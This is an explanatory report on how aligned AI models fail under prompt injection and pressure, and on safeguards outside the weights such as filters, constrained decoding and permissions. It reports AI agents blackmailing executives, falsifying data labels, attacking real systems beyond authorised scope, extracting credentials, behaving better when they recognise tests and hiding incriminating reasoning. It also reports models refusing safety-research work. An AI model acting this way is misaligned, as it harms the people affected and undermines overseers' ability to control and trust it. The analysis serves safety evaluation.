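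Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another outside measure in December 2026, an index that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones. The index gives refusals more weight because it deliberately covers harms that almost everyone condemns. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developers' services and open-weight models on its own machines without safety filters, which reflects what a determined user would face in each case. A gap between a closed and an open model may therefore come from filters, training or both.

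### How far the rates have fallen

The clearest evidence of progress is a comparison of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in the same test. With the safeguards off in both cases, the injection rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0%, and the number of vulnerable browsing scenarios fell from 81 to 11. Changes to the model must account for most of such a large drop, which is strong evidence against any argument that weight-space alignment can't make a system much more reliable.

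Progress has been uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol was barely more resistant to injection than GPT-5.5, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, compared with 20.8%. cozypet, a personal site citing the Opus 4.8 card, reports that the model was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agent settings. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying it adjusted what both models refuse "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". New training can evidently raise a failure rate that earlier training had lowered, which is a reason to test each release.

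Comparisons over longer periods are much less reliable because the tests change. Anthropic retired one prompt injection benchmark because its models now failed too rarely for the results to distinguish between them. In programming tests, attacks on Opus 4.6 never succeeded, but Shade succeeded in 7.03% of attempts on the later Opus 4.8. The newer model may be weaker or the newer test may be harder, and it is impossible to tell which from these two figures.

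Attack success rates in public competitions have declined little. In an agent challenge that Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK's AI Security Institute, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4%. In a later competition on hidden instructions, Gray Swan counted 8,648 successes in more than 272,000 attempts, or about 3.2%, even though an attack counted only if the agent also concealed it from the user. The November 2026 figure was 2.8%. These figures don't establish a trend, because the models, goals and rules differed each time and the models ranged from weak to strong. They suggest that people who can adapt their attacks still find failures across the range of available models.

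Even the lowest of these rates can matter at scale, because one attack on a public page reaches every agent that reads it. If 100,000 agents read the page and each had a 0.2% chance of obeying the attack, about 200 would obey. But 0.2% is an average over many attacks and scenarios. An attack that worked as often as those in Opus 5's one weak computer-use scenario would succeed with about 7,500 agents, while an attack aimed at one of the other 13 scenarios might succeed with none.

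## How do aligned models behave under pressure?

Prompt injection needs an attacker, but models also break rules when nobody has told them to. They do so far more often in some situations than in others, and in a few they fail in nearly every run, which is too often to be explained by unlucky sampling.

Pressure here means anything that makes it harder for a model to do its task while following the rules. It can come from a long conversation, an assigned goal that conflicts with a rule, or a task that the model can't finish within its permitted scope. Signs of a test also affect the model's behaviour, which makes every other measurement harder to interpret.

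### Long conversations

Claude Opus 5 failed simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm far more often than single requests on the subject, partly because each extra reply is another chance to fail. OpenAI ran similar tests on GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, using simulated users who responded to the model's replies. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. But OpenAI scored each message separately and Anthropic scored whole conversations, so their rates can't be compared directly. OpenAI also built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the results don't estimate failure rates in ordinary use.

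Lapses within a conversation are unlikely to be independent, because a model's earlier replies are part of the input for its next one. A poor reply can make another more likely, much as a harmful opening makes a harmful continuation more likely. One unlucky sampled reply can therefore make further failure probable.

### Goals that conflict with rules

In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers as office agents in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model has access to a company's email and is told to pursue a certain goal. It then reads that an executive who is having an affair plans to replace it that afternoon. The researchers ran the scenario 100 times for each model and counted how often the model tried to blackmail the executive.

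In a test scenario that combined a threat of replacement with a conflict over goals, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, none of the models did. Because the scenario was artificial and the researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to protect its goal, the rates are weak evidence of how often office agents blackmail people. They do show that a model that behaves well in one situation can behave badly almost every time in another.

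The models in that study are now old. More recently, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined GPT-6 Astra shortly before its release. According to OpenAI, Apollo gave the model a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models and checked whether it falsified the data labels. GPT-5.6 Sol had falsified them in 36 of 100 runs. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), and in none of 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm welfare. When asked follow-up questions after a falsification, Astra sometimes repeated the false claim to a human or withheld a correction.

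Conflicts of this type don't always produce bad behaviour. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) looked for sabotage by four frontier models acting as coding assistants on safety research inside an AI company, and found no confirmed cases. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused the work openly, citing concerns such as involvement in their own training. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which developed the method, later found no sabotage by Astra either.

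### Tasks that a model can't finish within its limits

Many of the worst recent incidents began when a model kept trying to complete a hard task. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a model must find a hidden string of text, called a flag, by a permitted route. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in one set of tests sometimes used prohibited actions or other shortcuts instead. GPT-5.4 did so most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview least often, in 7.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 12.6% of runs.

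In July 2026, the behaviour went beyond the test environment. AISI ran a difficult challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately allowing internet access and switching off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions, across 10 of the runs, that agents aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project and used false identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

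The 10 runs included 9 of the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%), 1 of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models. The runs affected one another, so these aren't clean failure rates. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The faulty prompt can't fully explain the behaviour, because AISI also saw it in some runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly.

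The instructions were also somewhat ambiguous. AISI acknowledges that it hadn't told the agents not to use the open internet or deceive people, because such instructions hadn't seemed necessary for models with alignment training. OpenAI points out that the prompt did list the networks in scope and name several systems as out of scope.

A larger incident had taken place two weeks earlier. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that autonomous agents had broken into its systems. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report attributes the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July, to a swarm of OpenAI's own agents. The agents had been working on an internal cybersecurity evaluation, and OpenAI describes difficult problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, as central to the incident.

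METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour separately and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, more than stealing the answers.

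AISI then built a simulation based on cases like those of July. It places a model in a hard cybersecurity evaluation where earlier attempts have failed and internet access seems to be on by accident. Other language models simulate the internet, so the model can't reach any real system. With the cyber classifiers off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (an attack through software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The targets were outside the scope of the test, and nobody had asked for the attacks.

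The wording of the instructions made a large difference. In results that OpenAI published with the model, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. Because 12% is well below 29.2%, the two sets of figures probably come from different scenarios or ways of counting, so only the 12% and the 0.4% can safely be compared.

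### Separating chance from the situation

A random failure appears in only some samples for the same input, while a systematic failure appears in most or all samples when a certain kind of situation arises. A tester can tell them apart by repeating identical runs.

Suppose the test contains many situations, and let $p$ be the chance that a given situation produces a failure in one run. Running each situation once gives only the average, $\bar p$. Running each one twice also gives the share of situations in which both runs fail, which estimates the average of $p^2$, written $\overline{p^2}$. From these two numbers the tester can calculate the correlation between two runs of the same situation:

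$$\rho = \frac{\overline{p^2} - \bar p^{\,2}}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

The correlation is zero if the model is equally likely to fail in every situation, and one if it always fails in some situations and never fails in the others. The average failure rate is 10% in every example below. The last column shows what the failure rate would be if software sampled three decisions for each situation and followed the majority.

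| How failures are distributed | Both of two runs fail | Correlation | Failure rate with a vote of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every situation fails 10% of the time | 1% | 0 | 2.8% |
| One situation in five fails half the time | 5% | 0.44 | 10% |
| One situation in ten always fails | 10% | 1 | 10% |

Voting helps only in the first row. Lowering the temperature is similarly limited because it favours whichever choice is already more likely. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in only 36% of runs, so if this depended on a single choice, greedy decoding would have made it honest every time. Under the same assumption, greedy decoding would have raised Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 100%.

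Agents make the comparison harder because two runs that start identically can soon differ. In AISI's simulation, the models that imitate the internet also produce sampled text, so some of the variation between runs may come from them and not from Astra. If a long run contained 200 decisions, a 29.2% failure rate could come from a 0.17% chance of a wrong choice at each one, or equally from a single decision that goes wrong 29.2% of the time. Greedy decoding would probably avoid most failures in both cases, but it would fail every time if the wrong choice at some step were the most likely one.

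OpenAI reports that in a subset of runs chosen as more likely to go out of scope, Astra's written reasoning covered the scope of the test every time, yet Astra still often violated it. Astra also frequently requested the user's permission. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even in some cases where its reasoning had identified the reply as automated. Help Net Security adds that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never requested permission. Astra's runs look more like a misapplied rule than an unlucky draw, because a model that overlooked the limit by chance would not discuss it first.

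AISI's test supports that reading, because a clearer statement of scope cut the rate from 12% to 0.4% without any change to the weights. OpenAI found a similar pattern in simulated coding tasks, where misaligned behaviour generally came from eagerness to finish the task and from treating actions as allowed unless the instructions clearly prohibited them. Training had apparently taught the model to obey explicit limits much more reliably than to infer the limits a reasonable person would assume.

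With this evidence, the cases can be sorted as follows:

| Case | Failures | Likely type |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail by Claude Opus 4 | 96% of 100 runs | Systematic |
| False labels from GPT-5.6 Sol | 36 of 100 runs | Mixed: the situation makes failure common, and sampling decides which runs fail |
| False labels from GPT-6 Astra | 17 of 10,000 runs | Mostly random |
| Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra | 60 of 499 runs, or 2 of 500 with a clear scope | Mixed, with a systematic dependence on wording |
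| Actions by Mythos 5 on the live internet | 9 of 43 runs | Unclear, because set-ups varied and agents reused one another's work |
| Attack on Hugging Face | About 700 of 1,200 agents | Systematic, but closer to one event than to 700 |

The agents in the last entry shared a task and exchanged messages, so they influenced each other's behaviour. The 58% participation rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often a lone agent would attack, but hundreds of separate sampling accidents seem unlikely to have produced a common plan.

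The argument that failures come from random sampling fits Astra's 17 false labels well but the blackmail poorly, because a model would probably have resorted to blackmail even without random sampling.

### How much further training has helped

If a failure comes from a wrong or incomplete rule, better training should be able to correct it. Consistent with this, Kutasov and colleagues found that training on ethical deliberation cut blackmail from 22% to 3% of test cases. There is similar evidence for other kinds of misbehaviour.

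In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a study of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They trained two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a short set of principles against such behaviour before acting, then tested them in more than 180 environments unlike those used in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, though some serious failures remained.

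OpenAI also reports large improvements from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The tests below ran without the usual safeguards or instructions, except for the test in the last row, which used the normal coding software.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for another way after an access warning | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
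| Followed improper instructions on a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused a misaligned outcome in office tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Received a serious misalignment flag in simulated coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after it finished training Astra, so the model can't have trained on them. It developed the planted-target test after the Hugging Face incident and says it created no matching training environments, although training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. The results are reasonable evidence that the training generalised to new situations. They don't isolate the effect of better data, because OpenAI attributes the gains to changes throughout training, from the pretraining text to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning.

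In the office tasks, OpenAI also tested the models with a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation. The policy reduced the rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra, because training had already removed most of the failures that the policy could prevent. Even with the policy, unauthorised transactions occurred in 4.3% of the relevant tests. That is a high rate for an agent that handles money, though the tasks were deliberately difficult.

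The coding result comes from tasks closer to ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to a certain point, and let each model write the next turn with simulated tools. A monitoring model flagged 73 serious cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 for Astra. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a secret credential from a running service and used it to read messages. Such failures are rare, but at Astra's rate a million similar tasks would produce about 630 flags. Flags for credential searches became more common, even though most other categories declined.

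In AISI's simulation, the rate of completed attacks rose from 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 29.2% for Astra, whereas in OpenAI's test the rate of attacks on a planted target fell from 55.4% to zero. Both tests involve a very hard hacking task and a tempting target outside its scope. Some of the rise may reflect skill, because Astra is a better hacker and would complete more of the attacks it attempted. But Help Net Security quotes AISI as finding more unsanctioned attack activity in general, including false identities and misleading comments. Astra may also have learned to avoid attacking a test's own infrastructure but not anyone else's. Training can evidently remove a failure in one setting while leaving a closely related one in place, or even making it more common.

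The gains don't automatically carry over to the next model. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision shows that testing can stop a model from reaching the public. It also suggests that OpenAI's training methods did not reliably produce the behaviour it wanted, even after the incidents of the summer.

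### When the model identifies the test

A low failure rate in a test is less reassuring if the model behaves well because it recognises the test. In Anthropic's blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it stated that it was being evaluated. A 2025 study by Apollo and OpenAI found evidence that awareness of being tested causes models to take fewer covert actions, so the fall in the rate of these actions from 13% to 0.4% after training may overstate what training would achieve in real use.

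The size of the possible error depends on how many runs the model recognises. If $a$ is the share it treats as tests, and it fails at rate $f_{\text{test}}$ in those and $f_{\text{real}}$ in the others, the measured rate is

$$f = a\,f_{\text{test}} + (1-a)\,f_{\text{real}}$$

In the extreme case where the model never fails in a run it recognises as a test, the real failure rate is $f_{\text{real}} = f/(1-a)$, where $f$ is the measured rate and $a$ is the share of runs it recognises. The real rate is twice the measured rate if the model recognises half the runs, and 20 times the measured rate if it recognises 95%. A thousand runs without a failure normally put the real rate below about 0.3%, but that limit rises to about 6% if only 50 of the runs seemed real to the model.

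In Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. The figure for GPT-5.5 at the high setting was 27.7%. Apollo told OpenAI that, because of this awareness and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model being aligned.

The coding tasks seemed more natural, but Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI kept only the tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags, compared with 53% fewer across all the tasks. Recognising tests therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole improvement, at least in ordinary coding. However, this check relies on what the models write in their reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra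 has more control over its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and includes less incriminating information in it.

A model's awareness that it is being tested could also make it look more dangerous than it is. Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that AISI's environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified errors in the simulation. If it attacked only because it correctly concluded that the targets weren't real, the 29.2% figure would overstate the danger. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of scope. A model that attacks targets it believes are simulated could therefore attack real ones by mistake.

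OpenAI now presents these results more cautiously. At launch on 3 September, its *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as "better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Six days later, OpenAI clarified in the system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" and asked readers to consider the zeros together with the remaining failures, the signs of test awareness and the limits of monitoring. The clarification did not change the measured rates, but it matters for results such as the zero on the planted target, which covered two invented services during unusually hard hacking challenges.

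According to OpenAI's summary, quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra (released in November 2026) scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it omitted known obstacles more often when describing its work and showed more signs of evaluation awareness. If the newer model recognises more tests and behaves better when it does, the same score would correspond to a higher failure rate in real use.

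## Which failures are thought to need limits outside the weights?

If a model can recognise a test, its measured failure rate may be too low, so developers have reason to add protections that still work when that rate is wrong. Some protections change how software selects an answer from the model's possible outputs. Others check the text going into or out of the model, or restrict what an agent can do regardless of what it writes. Only a few offer a firm guarantee, while the rest are statistical, like training, and can fail on the same inputs that training fails to cover.

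### Choosing among sampled answers

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest form of inference-time alignment. Software draws $n$ answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

This tilts the model's probabilities much as RLHF does. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the reference model's answers that score below $y$. If ties are too rare to matter, $y$ wins when it appears in one of the $n$ draws and the other $n-1$ answers all score lower. Its new probability is therefore

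$$\pi_n(y) = n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,F(y)^{n-1} = n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{(n-1)\log F(y)}$$

The best-of-n distribution is an exponential tilt with $\log F(y)$ as the reward and $1/(n-1)$ as $\beta$, so drawing more answers is like weakening the KL penalty. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) treats RLHF, DPO, reward-guided decoding and best-of-n as different ways of approximating the same optimum. The match is imperfect because $F(y)$ depends only on an answer's rank. Wang and colleagues note that with a finite number of draws, best-of-n may not approximate the tilt for the reward itself.

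The method also can't shift a model's output distribution very far. Aminian and colleagues cite a bound of $\log n - 1 + 1/n$ on the KL divergence from the reference model, which is about 2.0 for 20 draws and only 5.9 for 1,000. By the formula above, no answer can become more than $n$ times as likely as before. If a jailbreak has cut the chance of a refusal to 0.1%, choosing among 20 answers can raise it to 2% at most.

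The benefit of best-of-n depends on the scorer and on how often the model fails. The table compares two extreme scorers when the software draws 20 answers.

| Chance that one answer fails | Failure rate if the scorer ranks bad answers last | Failure rate if the scorer ranks bad answers first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | about 10⁻⁵⁴ | 3.9% |
| 1.6% | about 10⁻³⁶ | 28% |
| 96% | 44% | nearly 100% |

If a perfect scorer picks the best of 20 answers, random failures almost disappear. But a model that fails 96% of the time, as Claude Opus 4 did in the blackmail scenario, would still fail in almost half of cases, because all 20 answers would be bad. A scorer that ranks bad answers above good ones makes rare faults common. Before training, 1.6% of the clinical notes in the table had several invented vital signs, and an auditor that always ranked those notes highest would raise the share to 28% without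 any change to the weights.

Aminian and colleagues note that drawing more answers makes this over-optimisation worse. A softer version picks one of the $n$ answers at random, giving each a chance proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Their theory and experiments suggest that this reduces over-optimisation, especially when the reward model is poor.

The scorer can also treat harm separately from helpfulness. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses one model for the reward $r$ and another for a harm score $c$, then ranks answers by $r - \lambda c$, where $\lambda$ is the weight given to harm. A developer sets a limit on the average harm score and uses a small set of sample prompts to find the $\lambda$ that just meets it. The experiments used 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each.

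In their results for a small Llama model, where lower costs are safer, tightening the cost budget from −4.00 to −4.50 raised $\lambda$ from 0.6 to 17.4, and no value of $\lambda$ could meet a budget of −5.00. Selection can only choose from outputs the model generates, so meeting a budget beyond some point requires changing the model.

The budget also limits only the average cost, so a model can meet it while still producing rare, severe failures. For example, if 99.9% of answers have a cost of −4.15 and the remaining 0.1% have a cost of 50, the average is about −4.10, which meets a budget of −4.00.

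### Steering the model while it writes

Reward-guided decoding intervenes before each token instead of waiting for complete answers. It reweights the next token by a score for the text so far:

$$p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; e^{w\, r(x,\, y_{\le t})}$$

The weight $w$ sets how strongly the software steers the output. In effect, the software adds $w\,r$ to each token's score before the softmax. In the earlier example with "Sorry", "Sure" and "That", a penalty of 5 on "Sure" cuts its probability from 4.7% to 0.03%, but not to zero.

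This has the same form as the tilt but only approximates it. To reproduce the tilt over whole answers, the software would have to average $e^{r/\beta}$ over every possible continuation of each candidate token, which is infeasible. In Chittepu and colleagues' tests, methods that applied a reward model for complete answers to unfinished ones did badly on helpfulness, while a method that learned to predict the eventual reward did best among the token-level methods.

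Steering every token may also be unnecessary. In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got their best results by steering only 20% to 80% of tokens, at the steps where the model was most uncertain. Steering only the opening tokens worked less well, so the token choices that matter don't all come at the start of a reply. But these results are average scores from a reward model, which don't show how many harmful replies remained.

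Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, counted harmful replies directly. Their method adjusts the model's input. Each token enters the network as a vector, called an embedding, and the method makes small random changes to the vectors of the prompt. OpenAI's moderation service scores the resulting replies for 13 categories of harm, and the highest category counts. If $X$ is the prompt's embeddings, $h$ the harm score of the reply they produce, and $U_1, \dots, U_N$ the random changes, the estimated direction of increasing harm is

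$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{h(X + \mu U_i) - h(X)}{\mu}\, U_i$$

where $\mu$ is the size of the changes. The software moves the embeddings a small step in the opposite direction and tries again, up to ten times, stopping once the score falls below 0.1. The steps are so small that the embeddings still correspond to the original words.

The researchers tested this on 2,000 disguised harmful requests. The number of replies that the moderation service flagged fell from 218 to 0 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 165 to 0 for Qwen3-14B, from 126 to 0 for Phi-3.5-mini, from 17 to 0 for gpt-oss-20b, and from 278 to 59 for Gemma 3 1B. On 210 similarly disguised harmless requests, the method did not raise the harm scores.

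The zeros are limited evidence that the method works, because it was designed to satisfy the same service that judged the replies. A harmful reply that the service missed would count as a success. Even if the service judged every reply correctly, no failures in 2,000 requests is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.15%. The adjustment also takes 12 to 28 seconds for each prompt that needs it, and requires access to the embeddings, which most commercial services don't provide.

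Saglam and Kalogerias say that their method "amplifies existing safety alignment; it does not fully substitute for it." The Gemma result is consistent with this, and they suggest that Gemma's safety training may be too thin for a nearby harmless reply to exist. Inference-time alignment therefore seems to get much of its strength from the weights, and the protection it adds is still probabilistic.

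### A guarantee about form

In grammar-constrained decoding, a developer specifies the permitted formats, and before each draw the decoder assigns a probability of exactly zero to every token that would break them. Ramnauth and colleagues give the example of Outlines, a software library that turns format rules into such a decoder and guarantees valid syntax. Unlike top-p sampling, a grammar removes tokens for being invalid, however likely they are.

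The customer-support agent from earlier had a 1.9% chance of denying a request. If the grammar permits only the other three actions, that chance becomes exactly zero, however an attacker words the request, but the agent also can't deny a request when it should. The chance of looking up the order rises from 63.7% to 64.9%.

A grammar guarantees the form of the output, not its meaning. It can ensure that a refund request contains an order number and an amount between 0 and 50, but not that the customer deserves a refund. Ramnauth and colleagues add that a poorly fitting grammar can make the output less fluent or less faithful.

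A grammar can change a decision for the worse. Suppose an agent assessing insurance claims would write "approved, subject to a manager's check" 89% of the time, "approved" 1% of the time and "denied" 10% of the time. The developer's grammar permits only "approved" and "denied". Of these two complete answers, the model is ten times as likely to write "denied". But the decoder works one token at a time, and 90% of the time it begins with "approved", after which the grammar forces the answer to end. The system therefore approves 90% of claims outright. All of its outputs satisfy the grammar, but 89% of them omit the manager's check that the model would have included.

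### Filters as a second judge

An input filter checks requests before the model sees them, and an output filter checks replies before the user does. Most filters are classifiers, models that estimate whether a text belongs to a forbidden category. Ramnauth and colleagues cite Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service as examples. Developers can update a filter without retraining the main model. But a filter learns from a limited set of labelled examples in fixed categories, so it can miss subtle harm or harmful text in other languages.

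A filter also needs a threshold, and a stricter one blocks more legitimate requests. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of harmful requests but wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 950 harmful ones and 4,995 harmless ones, so 84% of the requests it blocks are harmless. This is hard to avoid when harmful requests are rare, because even a small error rate on harmless requests applies to a much larger group.

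OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, acknowledges that the checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and some long-running agent tasks that have no obvious link to hacking. When the checks pause a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. For programs that call the model directly, the task simply stops.

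### How layers combine

Two imperfect protections can be much better than one, but only if they fail on different inputs. If a model complies with 0.2% of harmful requests and an input filter misses 5% of them, multiplying the two gives 0.01%. That calculation assumes the errors are independent. The correct formula is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{model fails}) \times P(\text{filter misses} \mid \text{model fails})$$

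If the filter misses half of the requests that get past the model, the combined rate is 0.1%. Out of a million harmful requests, 1,000 succeed instead of 100, even though the filter misses 5% of them overall in both cases.

The errors don't need to be closely related for this to happen. If the model fails with probability $p$, the filter with probability $m$, and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, then

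$$P(\text{both fail}) = pm + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,m(1-m)}$$

With $p = 0.2\%$ and $m = 5\%$, a correlation of only 0.09 gives the tenfold increase. A developer has to test the filter on the requests that the model fails on, because testing the two separately can't detect the correlation.

The share of successful prompt injections that safeguards let through seems to vary between models. In Anthropic's programming tests, the lighter safeguards let through about a third of the injections that succeeded against Opus 5 and about nine-tenths of those that succeeded against Mythos 5, though few injections succeeded.

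Adding more filters of the same type brings diminishing returns. Wang and colleagues work out the accuracy of $m$ judges who combine their scores, on the assumption that the scores follow a normal distribution. If every pair of judges has a correlation of $\eta$, the accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{\sigma^2\,(1 + \eta(m-1))}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ measures how noisy each judge is. With $\sigma = 1$, one judge is right 84% of the time. Ten independent judges together would be right 99.9% of the time, but with a correlation of 0.5 they reach only 91%, and no number of further judges could raise this above about 92%.

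A useful extra layer therefore needs different information or a different kind of check. OpenAI combines trained refusals with classifiers on its systems and offline detection that looks for abuse afterwards. Some of the classifiers use the model's internal state instead of its text. For Astra, the company also gave its safeguards more context from across conversations, since a single message may look harmless. These layers probably share fewer errors than three text classifiers would, but a request that looks completely ordinary could still pass them all.

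### Rules that the model has to apply

Written rules in an agent's instructions work only if the model follows them, so they aren't a separate layer of control. Ramnauth and colleagues point out that prompting for a behaviour can't guarantee it.

Bandara and colleagues' framework is a detailed attempt to make such rules work. Before each consequential action, the agent states what it intends to do, reviews the rules that apply, and reasons about whether they permit the action. It then proceeds, revises its plan or asks a person to decide, and the system logs the reasoning. Some rules apply to every agent, some to one workflow, some to one role, and some only in special circumstances such as a supply disruption. When these four layers conflict, the more general rule takes precedence. Each rule comes with a reason, because the designers expect an agent to apply a rule more reliably when the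 rule is explained.

The framework was tested on a system that manages orders for supermarkets, using four scenarios that were each run ten times with different wording. The agent made the right decision in 38 of the 40 runs, and the checks added an average of 0.65 seconds per action. With so few runs, the true error rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 17%.

One of the errors shows the limits of the approach. The agent had a $45,000 order to place, and a rule required human approval for any order above $10,000. It asked for approval in nine runs out of ten. In the other run, it found the right rules and recognised the conflict but still reached the wrong conclusion. Bandara and colleagues attribute the error to ambiguous wording in the input. The wording would not have affected a payment system that compares the two numbers.

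Bandara and colleagues argue that external rules can't cover situations nobody foresaw, whereas an agent that understands a rule's purpose can extend it. The argument is serious, but their evidence is thin. In their example, an agent declined to contact an unverified supplier, but the rules already limited it to suppliers on the verified list. The study also didn't compare this approach with external enforcement, so it can't show which works better. They themselves recommend adding a deterministic check wherever an application needs certainty.

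### Limits on what an agent can do

A hard limit applies to an action after the model has chosen it, however likely that choice was. A permission controls which files, accounts or tools an agent can use. A sandbox isolates a program from other systems. A confirmation rule holds an action until a person approves it. Ramnauth and colleagues compare such measures with shielding in robotics, where a separate controller blocks certain actions even if the robot's learned behaviour selects them.

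An agent without permission to delete a database cannot delete it through its normal tools, provided the permission system works. This holds for every prompt, so the developer doesn't have to estimate how attackers will behave. It also holds if the model is replaced.

These limits work only if they are configured well. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, the isolation that should have separated the agents failed. OpenAI says it has since strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring in its training systems. Confirmation can also fail, because someone who receives hundreds of routine requests a day may approve a harmful one without reading it.

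A limit also covers only what somebody can specify, and "be empathetic" is harder to write as code than "no transfer above $500". As Ramnauth and colleagues point out, the same reply may support one person and harm another, and a conversation can drift into bad advice without any single message breaking a rule. In their view, a safeguard can generally cover many behaviours weakly or a few strongly. Their system uses an observer that checks the model's proposed output against written constraints, and blocks, rewrites or redirects it. This covers more than a permission can, but the observer can misinterpret the conversation.

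Even a precise limit may restrict the wrong quantity. A developer who thinks only about single large transfers might cap each one at $500. An agent that makes a million transfers a day could then, in theory, lose $500 million in a day. A $20,000 limit on the daily total would keep the day's losses to that amount.

Restricting an agent's actions also does not correct a wrong objective. An office agent can blackmail someone using only the email access its job requires, and a research agent can falsify data labels with a tool it is allowed to use. Tighter permissions can reduce the damage, but the agent would still pursue the wrong goal with whatever access remained.

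### Which remedy fits which failure

Cai and colleagues argue that a remedy should match the type of error behind a failure, and they call a failure to do this "control mismatch". Matching remedies to errors also gives a rough guide to which failures need limits outside the weights.

| Failure | Why training alone may fall short | What can help from outside | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but catastrophic content | No practical test can confirm a rate of one in a billion | Separate filters, and restricted access to dangerous capabilities | Requests that fool both the model and the filters |
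| Instructions in untrusted text | Attackers can search for wording that works | Few permissions while the agent handles such text, and confirmation for sensitive actions | Harm through actions that are still permitted |
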